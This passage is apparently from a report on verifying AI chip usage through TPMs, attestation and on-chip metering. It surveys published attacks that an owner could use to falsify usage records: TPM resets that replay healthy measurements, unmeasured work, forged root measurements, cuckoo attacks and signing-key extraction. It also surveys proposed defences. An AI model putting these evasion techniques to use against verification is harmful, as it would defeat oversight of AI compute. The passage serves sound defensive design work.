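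The same paper showed a way around Kauer's repair. On Intel processors, the most popular software for starting a dynamic root of trust was an open-source program called tboot. Its code was measured, but some of the data that controlled the code was not. An attacker who altered that data could refill even the dynamic registers after the computer woke from sleep. Han and colleagues did this on four configurations, two with each version of the TPM. The tboot project adopted their patch. A special starting value for a register is therefore useful only if the code that runs next is sound.

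Data-centre hardware can do without this sleep state, so this flaw need not affect a metered AI chip. But the flaw arose because the TPM could lose power while the rest of the machine kept its memory, and designers of a metered chip would have to check every power-saving mode and partial reset for the same problem.

### Two machines in 2025

In *Not Discrete Enough* (2025), Werling, Zahin and Seifert showed that the weakness Kauer discovered was still there. They tested a Lenovo laptop and a desktop with an ASRock motherboard, both with the same model of discrete TPM from Infineon. Both ran Windows 11 with BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, in its default configuration. In that configuration, the TPM holds the disk key and releases it at startup if two registers have the expected values, so the user doesn't have to type a separate password.

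With brief access to the motherboard and the ability to start the machine from a USB stick, the researchers reset the TPM without resetting the rest of the machine, then gave it the measurements of a normal Windows startup. The TPM released the key, and they could read and change everything on the disk. The attack took less than ten minutes on each machine, most of it spent on the hardware, and the equipment cost at most five dollars. They had also confirmed in internal tests that it worked against Linux disk encryption.

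Werling and colleagues tested only two machines, both with the same model of TPM, and they accept that some designs may tie the TPM's reset to the system's, which would prevent the attack. But the two machines connected the TPM in different ways, and neither manufacturer had prevented it from being reset separately. Werling and colleagues also cite work from 2024 that reset discrete TPMs using software alone.

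They considered several defences and found most of them wanting:

- Encrypting the traffic between the processor and the TPM stops eavesdroppers, but here the attacker communicates with the TPM openly, as any operating system would.
- A firmware password is meant to stop someone from starting another operating system, but people with access to the hardware have many ways around it.
- Recent Linux kernels can notice a reset, because a secret seed inside the TPM changes each time. The attacker was running a Linux kernel of their own, though, and could turn the check off.

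Designers could also hide the log and the register values from the operating system. Han and colleagues argued that the specification should say how to protect or remove the healthy measurements in the log, so that an attacker could not reuse them. Werling and colleagues think hiding them would only slow an attacker down. It would also deprive verifiers of the log they need to explain a register's value. Secrecy would help even less with a usage log, because its owner could invent entries without having seen any real ones.

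Werling and colleagues recommend fixing existing machines by requiring a PIN or password in addition to the register check. This works because a thief doesn't know the PIN. It wouldn't protect a metered AI chip, because the owner, who would have a reason to reset the register, would also know the PIN.

### Is a TPM inside the processor safer?

For new machines, Werling and colleagues recommend building the TPM into the processor or its chipset, which removes the exposed wires. They argue that firmware TPMs therefore have a much smaller practical attack surface than discrete TPMs, which many people still regard as the gold standard.

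Firmware TPMs have failed too, and Werling and colleagues list some of the failures. In 2023, a team that included Werling and Seifert broke AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's supply voltage. This compromised the secure processor on which the TPM runs, so adding a PIN no longer protected the disk. In 2020, another group found that Intel's firmware TPM and discrete TPMs from STMicroelectronics could reveal information about their secret keys through the time they took to sign something. Both companies issued updates.

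The sleep flaw affected firmware TPMs as well as discrete ones, according to *BitLeaker*, slides from a 2019 Black Hat talk. *Napper*, a tool from the same researchers, checks discrete TPMs and Intel's firmware TPM for the flaw. Moving the TPM into the processor removes the wires between them, but the TPM still depends on the firmware to handle changes of power correctly.

For a usage log, the case for integration is stronger than this record might suggest. Any owner can carry out a reset that costs five dollars and takes ten minutes, while a voltage attack on a processor requires skill and laboratory equipment. Integration helps less against an owner with a state's resources. A successful attack on the processor can also be worse than a reset, because an owner who obtained the signing key could forge quotes without changing any register.

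### What the counters and the clock reveal

Unlike TPM 1.1, TPM 2.0 lets a remote party see signs of a reset. Every quote includes four values that help a verifier detect interruptions. The Trusted Computing Group's library specification defines these values as follows.

| Value | When it changes | What it tells a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reset count | Rises by one each time the TPM starts with its previous state lost | The registers have started again since the last quote |
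| Restart count | Rises after a sleep or a dynamic launch, and returns to zero when the reset count rises | The machine has been interrupted, and some registers may have started again |
| Clock | Advances in milliseconds while the TPM has power | The order in which the TPM signed its quotes |
| Safe flag | Turns off after a sudden loss of power, until the TPM next saves its clock | Whether the clock may be repeating earlier readings |

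The specification gives an example of why a reset count is needed. A machine attests to trusted software, switches to untrusted software for one transaction, then resets and attests again. Without the count, a verifier who saw two good quotes could not tell that the machine had reset between them.

Suppose a verifier receives a quote on Monday with a reset count of 41. If the count is still 41 on Tuesday, the register has not been reset, and the verifier can continue from Monday's value. If it is 42, the register has started again, regardless of what the log contains. Under the specification's definition, the TPM 2.0 resets by Han and colleagues and by Werling and colleagues should both have raised the count, because in each case the TPM started without its previous state.

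The count does not show why the TPM reset. An ordinary restart, a power cut and an attack all raise it by one. A verifier can learn more by comparing the count with the restarts the owner has reported. If the owner reports one restart and the count has risen by two, the owner has to explain the extra reset.

The clock is less reliable. The specification requires it to run within 15% of the true rate and lets authorised software adjust the rate by a further 15%, so an adversary with that authority could make it run up to 32.5% fast or slow. Software can also set the clock forward, to make up for time when the TPM had no power, but cannot set it back.

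But a sudden loss of power can take the clock back to its last saved reading. The TPM saves the clock to permanent memory only occasionally, because frequent writing would wear that memory out. The specification allows up to 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes, between saves. The Trusted Computing Group warns that someone who controls the power could stop the clock from advancing by repeatedly cutting it off. Each interruption would raise the reset count, so a verifier should always read that count along with the clock. The group also suggests that the machine have an outside time-stamping service sign its TPM's time now and then, to give the log some fixed reference points.

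The owner can set both counts and the clock to zero by clearing the TPM, as a new owner of a computer would do. This usually doesn't help a cheat, because clearing also makes the old owner's signing key inaccessible, so the TPM can no longer sign under the identity the verifier knows. A signing key that survived clearing would remove this protection, so a maker that installed one in a metered chip at the factory would also have to prevent the owner from setting the counts to zero.

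### Why disk encryption gains nothing from them

The attack on BitLocker worked on the two machines in Berlin even though their TPMs had a reset count. Disk encryption has no remote verifier to compare the count with an earlier value. The TPM controls the release of the key, and in the default configuration it checks only whether the registers hold the right values at that moment.

A TPM 2.0 can also make the release of a secret depend on the reset count. But the count rises every time an honest owner starts the machine, so a disk key tied to a count of 41 would become unusable after the next start. The count is useful only to someone who keeps earlier readings and can tolerate a change while asking for the reason, as a verifier of usage logs could.

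### What a TPM can remember after a reset

A reset clears the PCRs but not the TPM's permanent memory, which engineers call non-volatile memory. Users can define small areas of it, called indices, and choose a type for each. Two of the types that Trusted Computing Group specifies would suit a log:

- A counter index holds a 64-bit number that software can only increase. If someone deletes the counter and creates another with the same name, the new one starts above every value that the old one reached.
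- An extendable index behaves much like a PCR. Software can only extend it, and it can keep its value through a reset.

Unlike a PCR, an index needs authorisation for every write. Its creator can require a password or set other conditions, such as particular PCR values. The maker of a metered chip could therefore let only the metering source add entries, which would remove half of the weakness described at the start of this section.

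Deletion must also be prevented, because an owner who deleted an extendable index and created it again would have a fresh start, just as after resetting a PCR. Only counters have built-in protection against this. Clearing the TPM also removes every index created with the owner's authority. The specification's solution is to create the index with the platform's authority, normally held by the manufacturer's firmware, and give it a deletion rule that nobody can satisfy, so that it lasts as long as the TPM.

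systemd has recently begun to use extendable indices as additional registers, under the name NvPCRs, because software already has uses for most of the 24 ordinary PCRs.

### How often can the TPM write?

Permanent memory wears out after a number of writes that depends on the technology the manufacturer chose. Flash memory, for example, is often rated for 100,000 writes. A counter that saved its value every minute would reach that limit in about ten weeks, while one that saved it every hour would last more than 11 years.

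The Trusted Computing Group's specification includes a hybrid index, which allows faster updates by keeping its working copy in ordinary memory and writing to permanent memory only occasionally. The specification treats hybrid and non-hybrid indexes differently when the power fails without warning.

The TPM also writes a hybrid counter to permanent memory at fixed intervals, for example every 4,096 steps. A sudden power cut erases the count since the last write, so the TPM moves the counter to the highest value it could have reached. In the specification's example, a stored value of 95,137 becomes 98,303. The counter never goes backwards, but it skips numbers. If each entry in a usage log carried a number from this counter, a verifier could not tell whether a gap came from a power cut or from deleted entries. At one entry a minute, a gap of 4,095 numbers would cover nearly three days of work.

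A hybrid extendable index can take an update every minute, but it loses its history after a TPM reset, as a PCR does, because the TPM initialises it again before the next update. The kind of index that keeps its history through a reset can't be updated that often.

A designer could combine a PCR with a permanent index. The chip would extend the PCR every minute and, once an hour, extend the index with the PCR's current value, which makes 8,760 permanent writes a year. If someone reset the TPM, the index would still commit the owner to all entries up to the last hourly write, and only later entries could be changed.

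The TPM already contains a small log built on similar lines. Its owner can have it audit chosen commands, so that each use of one updates a digest inside the TPM:

audit_new = H(audit_old || command || response)

The TPM adds hashes of each audited command and its response to a running digest, while untrusted software outside the TPM keeps the full list. When the TPM signs the digest, that log ends, and the next audited command starts a new one and raises a permanent audit counter. According to the specification, the counter rises at the start of a log, and only when there is something to record, so that nobody can dismiss a missing log as irrelevant. If an owner produced logs 16 and 18 but not 17, a verifier would know that a log with at least one audited command was missing. The digest survives an orderly shutdown, but a sudden power cut erases it, and clearing the TPM resets the counter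 to zero.

### From a trusted log to a trusted counter

Researchers in distributed computing had reached a similar design for a different reason. Some services run on several machines so that they keep working if a few fail or send false information. If no part of any machine is trustworthy, such a service can't tolerate more than a third of its machines misbehaving. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) started from this known limit and proposed giving each machine a small trusted log that it could add to but not alter, and whose contents it could prove to the others.

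*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) explains why this helps. The most damaging thing a lying machine can do is equivocate, which means telling different things to different parties. It can't do this if it has to enter each statement in a log that it can't rewrite. A service that had needed four machines to survive one liar then needs only three. The owner of an AI chip could also equivocate, by showing a regulator one usage log and a foreign inspectorate another.

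A trusted log needs trusted storage, though, and Levin and colleagues feared that designers would be reluctant to rely on having it. The log would also fill up, so machines would sometimes have to shorten it. Levin and colleagues reduced the trusted part to little more than a signing key and a counter that never goes down. To certify a statement, the device takes the statement's hash and a new counter value, checks that the counter would not go backwards, and signs the hash together with the old and new values. It then moves the counter to the new value, so no second statement can have the same place in the sequence.

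With the toy log, the device would sign 12 hours as the step from 0 to 1, 5 hours as the step from 1 to 2, and 30 hours as the step from 2 to 3. The owner keeps the signed entries. A verifier asks the device to sign a nonce without advancing the counter, sees that the counter is at 3, and demands entries that cover every step up to 3. If the owner withholds the entry for 30 hours, the step from 2 to 3 is missing. If the owner tries to replace it with an entry for 3 hours, the device can sign that entry only as a step starting at 3.

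This design has no register to refill. Restarting the machine doesn't change the counter, and deleting it doesn't give the owner a clean one, because the device gives every new counter an identity it has never used before. The device also keeps its last few signed statements, so a power failure between signing and saving doesn't leave a permanent gap in an honest owner's log.

Each entry requires a signature and a lasting change to the counter, so the limit on writes to permanent memory applies here too. Signing one hash for each hour's entries would keep writes low. Levin and colleagues built their design on trusted hardware already on sale, and noted that the TPMs of the time had four counters that could only increase.

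A permanent counter would also help a verifier who first examines a chip five years after its installation and has no earlier quotes to compare with a PCR or a reset count. If the chip had signed one entry an hour, the counter would read about 43,800, and the owner would have to produce an entry for each count or admit that some were missing.

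## What false histories can pass with the registers intact?

A permanent counter shows whether any signed entry is missing, but a log that is complete, in order and freshly signed can still be false, even if nobody has reset a register. A component may have run without being measured, or someone may have altered the code that makes the first measurement. The verifier may have relied on part of the log that the hash does not cover. The signature may have come from a different machine, or from a key that someone extracted from its chip.

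### A component that nobody measured

Measured boot assumes that every component measures whatever it starts or relies on. If a component skips a measurement, both the log and the register lack it, so they still agree, and even TPMSpy would miss the omission.

Keylime advises verifiers to check the hash of every program that the firmware launches. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. If the root of trust is sound, and the verifier knows that every component in the log measures whatever it starts, then nothing can have run unmeasured. The same reasoning applies across logs, so a verifier should trust an IMA log only if the boot log shows a sound kernel. But the argument depends on someone knowing how each approved component behaves, and approved components have bugs.

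*CVE-2024-13745, EDK II* (Suhanov, 2026) describes one such bug in TianoCore's open-source firmware. A disk's partition table records how the disk is divided and what settings apply to each part. One piece of the firmware reads this table to use it, and another reads it to measure it into PCR 5. The two pieces handle damaged or odd tables differently, so with a specially prepared disk, the firmware can measure one table and use another, and the operating system may read a third.

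Every program that runs on such a machine can be genuine and correctly measured. Only the data differs, and the log has a record where the verifier expects one. Suhanov notes that a partition table can include security settings, and that at least one earlier Windows flaw depended on an attacker being able to change one.

Suhanov reported the problem privately in December 2024, asked a year later whether the maintainers intended to fix it, and got no answer. At publication in May 2026, Suhanov knew of no fix and advised against trusting PCR 5's record of the disk layout. The proposed fix is either to have both pieces of firmware read the table with the same code or to have the measuring piece stop as soon as anything looks wrong.

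A metered AI chip would have a similar weakness if it could do useful work that its meter did not count. If the meter counted only operations in the chip's matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in training, the owner could move some of the work to the general-purpose cores. That work would run more slowly, but the log would omit it even though every entry was accurate. The designers would have to place the counter where no work can bypass it. Metering a second quantity, such as power, would also help, since the owner would have trouble explaining a draw of 600 watts during an hour logged as idle.

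### A false first measurement

The induction starts from the root of trust for measurement and assumes that nobody can change it. Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues (*BIOS Chronomancy*, 2013) found that the root on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop met neither the TPM specification for PCs nor the guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The root was part of the firmware, and software could rewrite it. Changing 51 bytes was enough to make the root send the TPM the measurement of clean firmware when the firmware was infected. A second piece of demonstration malware survived attempts to replace the infected firmware with a clean copy.

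Butterworth and colleagues thought the attack would apply broadly because every root of trust they had seen was in rewritable firmware. In their fix, the firmware computes a checksum of itself while the TPM's clock times it, and a version altered to hide a change should take measurably longer. This detected both pieces of malware on a real manufacturer's firmware. However, the verifier has to know how fast the processor is, and that knowledge is less reliable if the owner can change the hardware.

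Intel fixed this problem by having the processor make the first measurement. Security engineer Matthew Garrett, writing as mjg59 (2023), explains in *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* how this prevents forgery. A feature called Boot Guard measures the firmware before it runs, using a TPM privilege level that only the processor can reach. Using that level changes the starting value of PCR 0, which was 3 in the strongSwan log. Altered firmware can send the TPM any measurement, but it can't use that level, so it can't produce the same final value.

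With this repair, no event log exists yet when the processor makes its measurements, so the firmware has to work out afterwards what they were and write the records itself. On one machine, the firmware got a Boot Guard record for PCR 7 wrong. The log no longer matched the register, and Garrett could not tell whether Secure Boot had been on. Garrett recorded the signals between the processor and the TPM, found the true measurement and put it into the log, which then matched. The method for calculating the right value did not seem to be publicly documented. If a metered chip's hardware extended the register directly, it would therefore also need to pass on a copy of each entry.

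Most measurements aren't protected by a special privilege level. Keylime points out that the TPM does not authenticate the component that sends it a measurement, so an attacker could add records to an IMA log that are indistinguishable from IMA's own. This does little harm to IMA, because an extra record does not remove the record of a bad file. The lack of authentication would matter much more in a usage log if software carried the figures from the meter to the register, because that software could send 3 hours instead of 30. A privilege level reserved for the metering source would close this gap.

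### A bank of registers left empty

Even unaltered firmware can allow a false history if it fails to extend every active bank, as the rules require and verifiers assume. In 2021, Chris Fenner of Google found this flaw in Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet. According to Google's *CVE-2021-42299*, when both the SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks were on, the firmware extended only the SHA-1 registers. PCRs 0 to 7 in the SHA-256 bank stayed at zero, so someone could start an operating system that made no measurements and then fill those registers with the history of a healthy Windows machine.

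The TPM and its signing key worked correctly throughout. Fenner showed that Microsoft's Device Health Attestation, which organisations use to check computers on their networks, would accept the false history and issue a health certificate. Firmware can fix this by extending all active banks. A verifier could also have asked for quotes over both banks, because the SHA-1 registers still held the measurements of what had really started.

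The Hacker News reported that the flaw had a severity score of 5.6 out of 10. It said the Surface Pro 4 and Surface Book were unaffected, but other companies' machines with similar firmware might be vulnerable. According to BleepingComputer, Microsoft patched the flaw, and the attack was highly complex and required the owner's credentials or physical access. The owner of a metered AI chip has both, so such scores can understate a flaw's importance for a usage log.

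### A log that the verifier misreads

The digests in a log don't protect everything recorded beside them, though a verifier may assume they do. Google's *attest* (2023), which documents the go-attestation library for building verifiers, warns against this assumption. It tells programmers not to use an event's type without further context, and to treat any type their program doesn't recognise as an error.

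The library's code applies the warning to individual fields. The copy of *secureboot.go* in the Debian archive marks a driver's recorded origin as "not tamper-proof" and usable only as a hint. The code also returns an error if a log's structure suggests that someone may have altered it after the firmware ran.

Even so, the library has had two serious flaws in how it read evidence. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes one of them, in which versions before 0.4.0 could accept a malformed quote that covered only some of the PCRs, or none. The verifier might then compare the log with register values that no TPM had signed and accept invented events. The later documentation describes a check that returns an error if any of the relevant registers is not covered by a quote.

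The other flaw, which NIST's *CVE-2026-12681 Detail* (2026) records, affected versions up to 0.6.0. The library started reading a list of trusted hashes at the wrong point, so it could treat a neighbouring field as part of the list. A crafted log could therefore add hashes to the list that the verifier checked the machine against. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.9 out of 10. The fix, as Corgea's *Go-Attestation* describes it, makes the library check that the neighbouring field's stated length fits the space available and then skip the field.

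Google generally advises that it is much safer to rely on the raw PCR values and use the log only for debugging. That works for a machine whose registers should end at known values. But *TPM Event Log*, in the Linux kernel documentation, quotes a passage saying that PCR contents are hard to interpret and that attestation is typically more useful with a log. With a usage log, a verifier has to rely on the log, because nobody can predict the final register value and the usage figures are recorded only in the log.

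The fix for a usage log therefore has to be in its format. The hash should cover every field that a verifier reads, including labels, and a short, fixed layout would reduce mistakes. A boot log has many record types, some with variable lengths and nested lists, while a usage entry might need only a chip number, a sequence number, a time and a count of operations.

### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

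A valid quote shows that a real TPM signed certain register values. The verifier also assumes that this TPM is in the machine it wants to check. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, calls an attack that exploits this assumption a cuckoo attack. Software on a corrupted machine forwards the verifier's request to a TPM in a healthy machine and returns that TPM's answer. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the log matches, but the quote and log describe the healthy machine instead of the corrupted one.

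Parno found no standard way to establish trust in the TPM of a particular machine, and showed that any straightforward approach was open to this attack. He used a formal model to identify several solutions, but judged none fully satisfying in practice. A tight time limit would not help much either, because forwarding a message within a building takes well under a millisecond, while a TPM's signature can take hundreds of times as long.

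Keylime's components do not check a machine's identity by default, but its documentation gives several ways to add such a check:

- The manufacturer can certify a key together with the device's serial number.
- The user can keep an inventory of which key belongs to which machine.
- The user can build a separate process that checks both the key and the machine's identity before enrolling it.

A customer can ask the cloud provider for the right key for a virtual machine's TPM. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers look up each virtual TPM's endorsement key. But virtual TPMs add the risk that a malicious host could clone a virtual machine along with its TPM and mix the answers from the two.

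A verifier can't rely on an inventory compiled by a dishonest owner. The manufacturer's certificate is better evidence, but it shows where the key was at the factory, and the owner may have moved it since. Suppose that a server has eight AI chips and one separate TPM that signs their usage log. The owner could move the TPM to a server with eight idle chips and put the busy ones somewhere else. The verifier would then receive an accurate log of the idle chips. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to put the signing key on the same piece of silicon as the metering source and the circuits that do the computing.

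### A signing key outside its chip

All these checks assume that the private signing key never leaves the TPM. An owner with a copy could sign any register value with any nonce. They could also forge the reset count and clock value, so the defences against register resets would fail too.

Researchers have extracted such keys in several ways. TPM-FAIL, a timing attack on TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics, became public in November 2019, ahead of a conference paper in 2020. The STMicroelectronics chip had the flaw even though it had passed a formal security evaluation. faulTPM, a 2023 voltage attack on AMD's firmware TPM, was harder to repair because it exploited the processor's physical behaviour. AMD responded that physical attacks are typically outside the scope of its processors' security protections.

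In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent server processors from Intel and AMD. These processors can run a customer's software in encrypted memory and sign statements about it, much as a TPM signs a quote. The researchers observed the traffic between the processor and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and recovered signing keys from fully updated machines. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so repeated values revealed information. They also used the keys to undermine the protection of AI workloads on Nvidia chips, which depends partly on the processor's attestation.

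Intel and AMD again said that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no fix. That position is easier to defend for a cloud service than for a chip whose owner is under inspection.

A designer could keep the key in a circuit that never writes it to outside memory, or use encryption that gives a different result each time, which takes more space and is slower. Each chip should also have its own key, so that extracting one does not compromise a whole fleet. Once a verifier learns that a key has leaked, it can reject later quotes from that key, but it can't tell which of the earlier ones were genuine.

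### Which matter most when the owner is the adversary?

Thomas and colleagues argue that hardware can make attestation reliable enough when the adversary has only software access. The owner of an AI chip also has physical access, so different failures matter most.

Omission probably matters most. The owner chooses what the chip runs and can search for work that the meter doesn't count, without breaking a key, opening the case or sending the verifier anything suspicious. A better hash function or signature wouldn't prevent this. Even if someone discovers the gap years later, nobody can recover entries that the chip never made.

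A wrong signer ranks next, after omission. It can do more damage, since the owner can invent the entire log, but it takes more effort if every chip has its own key. If extracting a key took three hours per chip, 10,000 chips would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. A state could do that, but it would have to keep all those people quiet and leave no marks that an inspector might find. A wrong signer would rank above omission if one stolen key could sign for many chips, if the signing TPM were easy to move, or if the meter were built so deeply into the arithmetic circuits that there was little left to omit.

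A false first measurement ranks third because manufacturers know how to make it difficult. They can put the root of trust in circuitry that software cannot rewrite, and they can build in only one bank so that none goes unused. An owner who could defeat that circuitry might be better off attacking the signing key.

Misreading ranks last, even though Google gave its library's 2026 flaw a higher severity score than the Surface flaw received. The verifier can correct its own software without touching the chips or needing the owner's cooperation. If it has kept the old quotes and logs, it can also recheck them with the corrected version and find what it missed.

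## What do AI chips attest today, and what do metering proposals ask of them?

Data-centre AI chips already have some of the parts that a signed usage log would need. Nvidia's recent chips contain a secret key, measure their own firmware and sign a report that a remote party can check. They also have counters that track how much arithmetic they do. The signed reports don't include these counts, and most metering proposals are plans for securely connecting the counters to the reports.

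### A key, 64 measurements and a signature

The signed report is part of confidential computing, a set of features that lets a cloud customer process data on a rented machine without the machine's operator being able to read it. The suspected adversary is therefore the operator, as it would be with a metered chip. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how the feature operates on the H100, the chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. They had to piece it together from scattered documents and their own experiments, because only one component of the system is open source. The main steps are these:

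1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique device key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code loads and checks the first piece of replaceable firmware. The chip then measures certain security settings and derives an attestation key from the measurements. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
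4. The chip signs a report that contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. The verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia has signed.

This resembles a TPM quote, but the 64 records describe the chip's present state. Gu and colleagues describe no register that accumulates a history and no accompanying event log. They also found that Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations name different processors on the chip as the source of the report. This difference doesn't matter to a cloud customer, who has to trust Nvidia anyway, but a foreign inspectorate would want to know exactly which circuit held the key.

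The measurements also cover less than their names suggest. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a programmer reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified driver on the host computer. The reply was that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself. The programmer concluded that the host would have to measure the driver, perhaps with IMA. The same would apply to any usage log the driver compiled.

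*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists basic physical attacks, such as listening in on the connection between the processor and the chip, as within the feature's scope, and sophisticated ones as outside it. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, can protect up to eight chips working together, including the links between them, but a large training run uses thousands.

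### A common protocol, with room for a log

The H100 sends its measurements using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets a computer request certificates and signed measurements from its components. DMTF, an industry association that maintains standards for managing computers, published version 1.4 as the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). Open-source PC firmware includes code that extends a component's measurements into the server's TPM, so measurements of an accelerator's firmware can also appear in an ordinary boot log.

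Since version 1.3, SPDM has had a command for fetching a "measurement extension log", its equivalent of a PC's event log. Products have been slower to adopt it. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes SPDM support in the switches and network cards that connect AI chips, but these devices use version 1.1. Nvidia's documentation (2025) lists the eight commands they accept, and none of them reads a log.

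AMD (2025) also advertises secure boot and attestation for its MI350 series of AI chips. These are based on a method called DICE, in which each stage of startup derives a new key from a measurement of the next, so changed firmware gets a different key. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* gives more detail about another product, the MA35D video card. The card's measurements include the version numbers of three pieces of firmware, and a reference file lists the values the verifier should expect.

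Two open-source designs could give a future AI chip a root of trust that outsiders can inspect. Caliptra, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that a chipmaker can build into a larger processor. It has 32 registers that work like PCRs, and its firmware keeps a log of what it has extended into them. Its signed quotes also include a reset count for each register. OpenTitan, a project led by Google and the non-profit company lowRISC, is a design for a complete security chip. It follows the DICE approach and has no dedicated bank of PCRs, although software running on it could maintain similar registers. Both designs could protect a usage log, but neither counts an accelerator's operations, so the figures would have to come from elsewhere.

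### Does any chip sign a record of its work?

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything the company's verifier can report about a chip. The current version has 37 entries. They cover the chip's model and identity, its firmware and driver versions, the state of its certificates, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the measurements matched. None reports operations performed, hours of use or energy consumed. An optional entry identifies the links between a chip and its switches, which might help show which chips were connected.

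Nvidia says the purpose of attestation is to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. An H100 that had trained models for a year would pass with the same result as one that had sat idle with the same firmware and settings.

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", which means that it had no working prototype. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some on-chip security features are already common because they help with cybersecurity, but that using them to log a chip's activities poses unsolved technical problems.

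Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are trying to build a record of work in software instead, according to *Part II* of a report on hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start, along with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who has the full logs can check which software and data went into a training run. But a developer can also run other software that keeps no such record, so the signatures don't show that the logs cover all of the chip's time.

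### Counters that firmware controls

According to Ansari, the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its connections to other chips, and measures its power use. Programmers use these performance counters to find out why a program is slow, but metering is harder than their existence suggests.

Software accesses the counters through firmware. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by an owner who wants a lower reading. Secure boot lets the chip run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with physical access can sometimes get unsigned firmware past the check by disturbing the chip's voltage. A common defence is for the chip to repeat important steps and compare the results.

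The counters also conflict with confidential computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that someone could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing, so Nvidia disables them in full confidential mode, which is meant for protecting real workloads. The counters therefore can't meter an H100 in that mode, though a separate development mode turns them back on. A purpose-built meter might avoid the conflict by passing only hourly totals to the signing hardware, since a total reveals much less than a detailed trace.

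Petrie and Aarne point out that power readings, which can serve as a cross-check, are hard to falsify without physically changing the equipment. But the readings give only an estimate of the number of operations, because programs differ in how efficiently they use the chip.

### Three places to put the meter

Ansari compares three architectures for on-chip metering. The "requires R&D" rating applies to on-chip metering as a whole, so it does not rank them.

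One architecture spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls logic the chip needs and holds a usage allowance that goes down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables that logic and the chip no longer works properly. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

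This works more like a prepaid electricity meter than a log. The chip stores only its remaining allowance, and the licensing authority does the signing. The roles are the reverse of those in measured boot, since the block generates the nonce and the authority signs it, which prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. An authority that had issued licences for 10²⁴ operations would know that the chip had done no more than that, but not when. The many blocks provide redundancy, but they lie exposed across the chip with no shared tamper-proof boundary.

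Another architecture puts a single guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of separate blocks, but is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much routing all of the chip's traffic through the guard would slow the chip.

The cheapest option is to adapt the existing performance counters and add logic that enforces a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, for the reasons given above. The comparison therefore suggests using adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guard processors for international verification.

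Any of these would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until chips with built-in guards displace older ones in frontier AI development. The two estimates are not independent, because Aarne worked on both.

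### A guard that watches the traffic

Petrie and Aarne call their version of the guard a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" checks what the accelerator does and signs statements about it, while a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, so the guard can treat the accelerator as a black box. One way to add an interlock to existing designs would be to replace the network card, which already handles traffic between servers.

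The simplest form of logging would take snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and store their hashes in secure hardware. The developer would keep the snapshots. In an audit, the developer would hand them over with the code and data that explain how each led to the next, and the auditor would check them against the hashes. As in measured boot, the auditor would use a small protected record to verify a large unprotected one. This would expose the developer's code and model to the auditor. Petrie and Aarne suggest opening the logs only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or after a delay that makes the secrets less valuable.

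A complete log of operations would be too large for each guard to hold. By one rough estimate, an accelerator would generate 10 kilobytes of descriptions a second. If 100,000 accelerators worked together and every guard kept the complete log, each guard would have to store a gigabyte a second.

Counting operations takes much less space, but adding up the counts of cooperating chips can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations.

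Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for each chip:

1. Each accelerator starts with its memory cleared, a new session number and a count of zero.
2. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, its interlock attaches a list of all the counts it knows.
3. The receiving interlock adds any chips it didn't have on its list. If a chip is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

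When B's result comes back, A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. The list for a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes. When results leave the cluster, a signed certificate with the detailed list can go with them, so someone can later combine several results without counting any chip twice. Each restart begins a new session at zero, so a verifier adding up all of a chip's work would also need to know that no session was missing.

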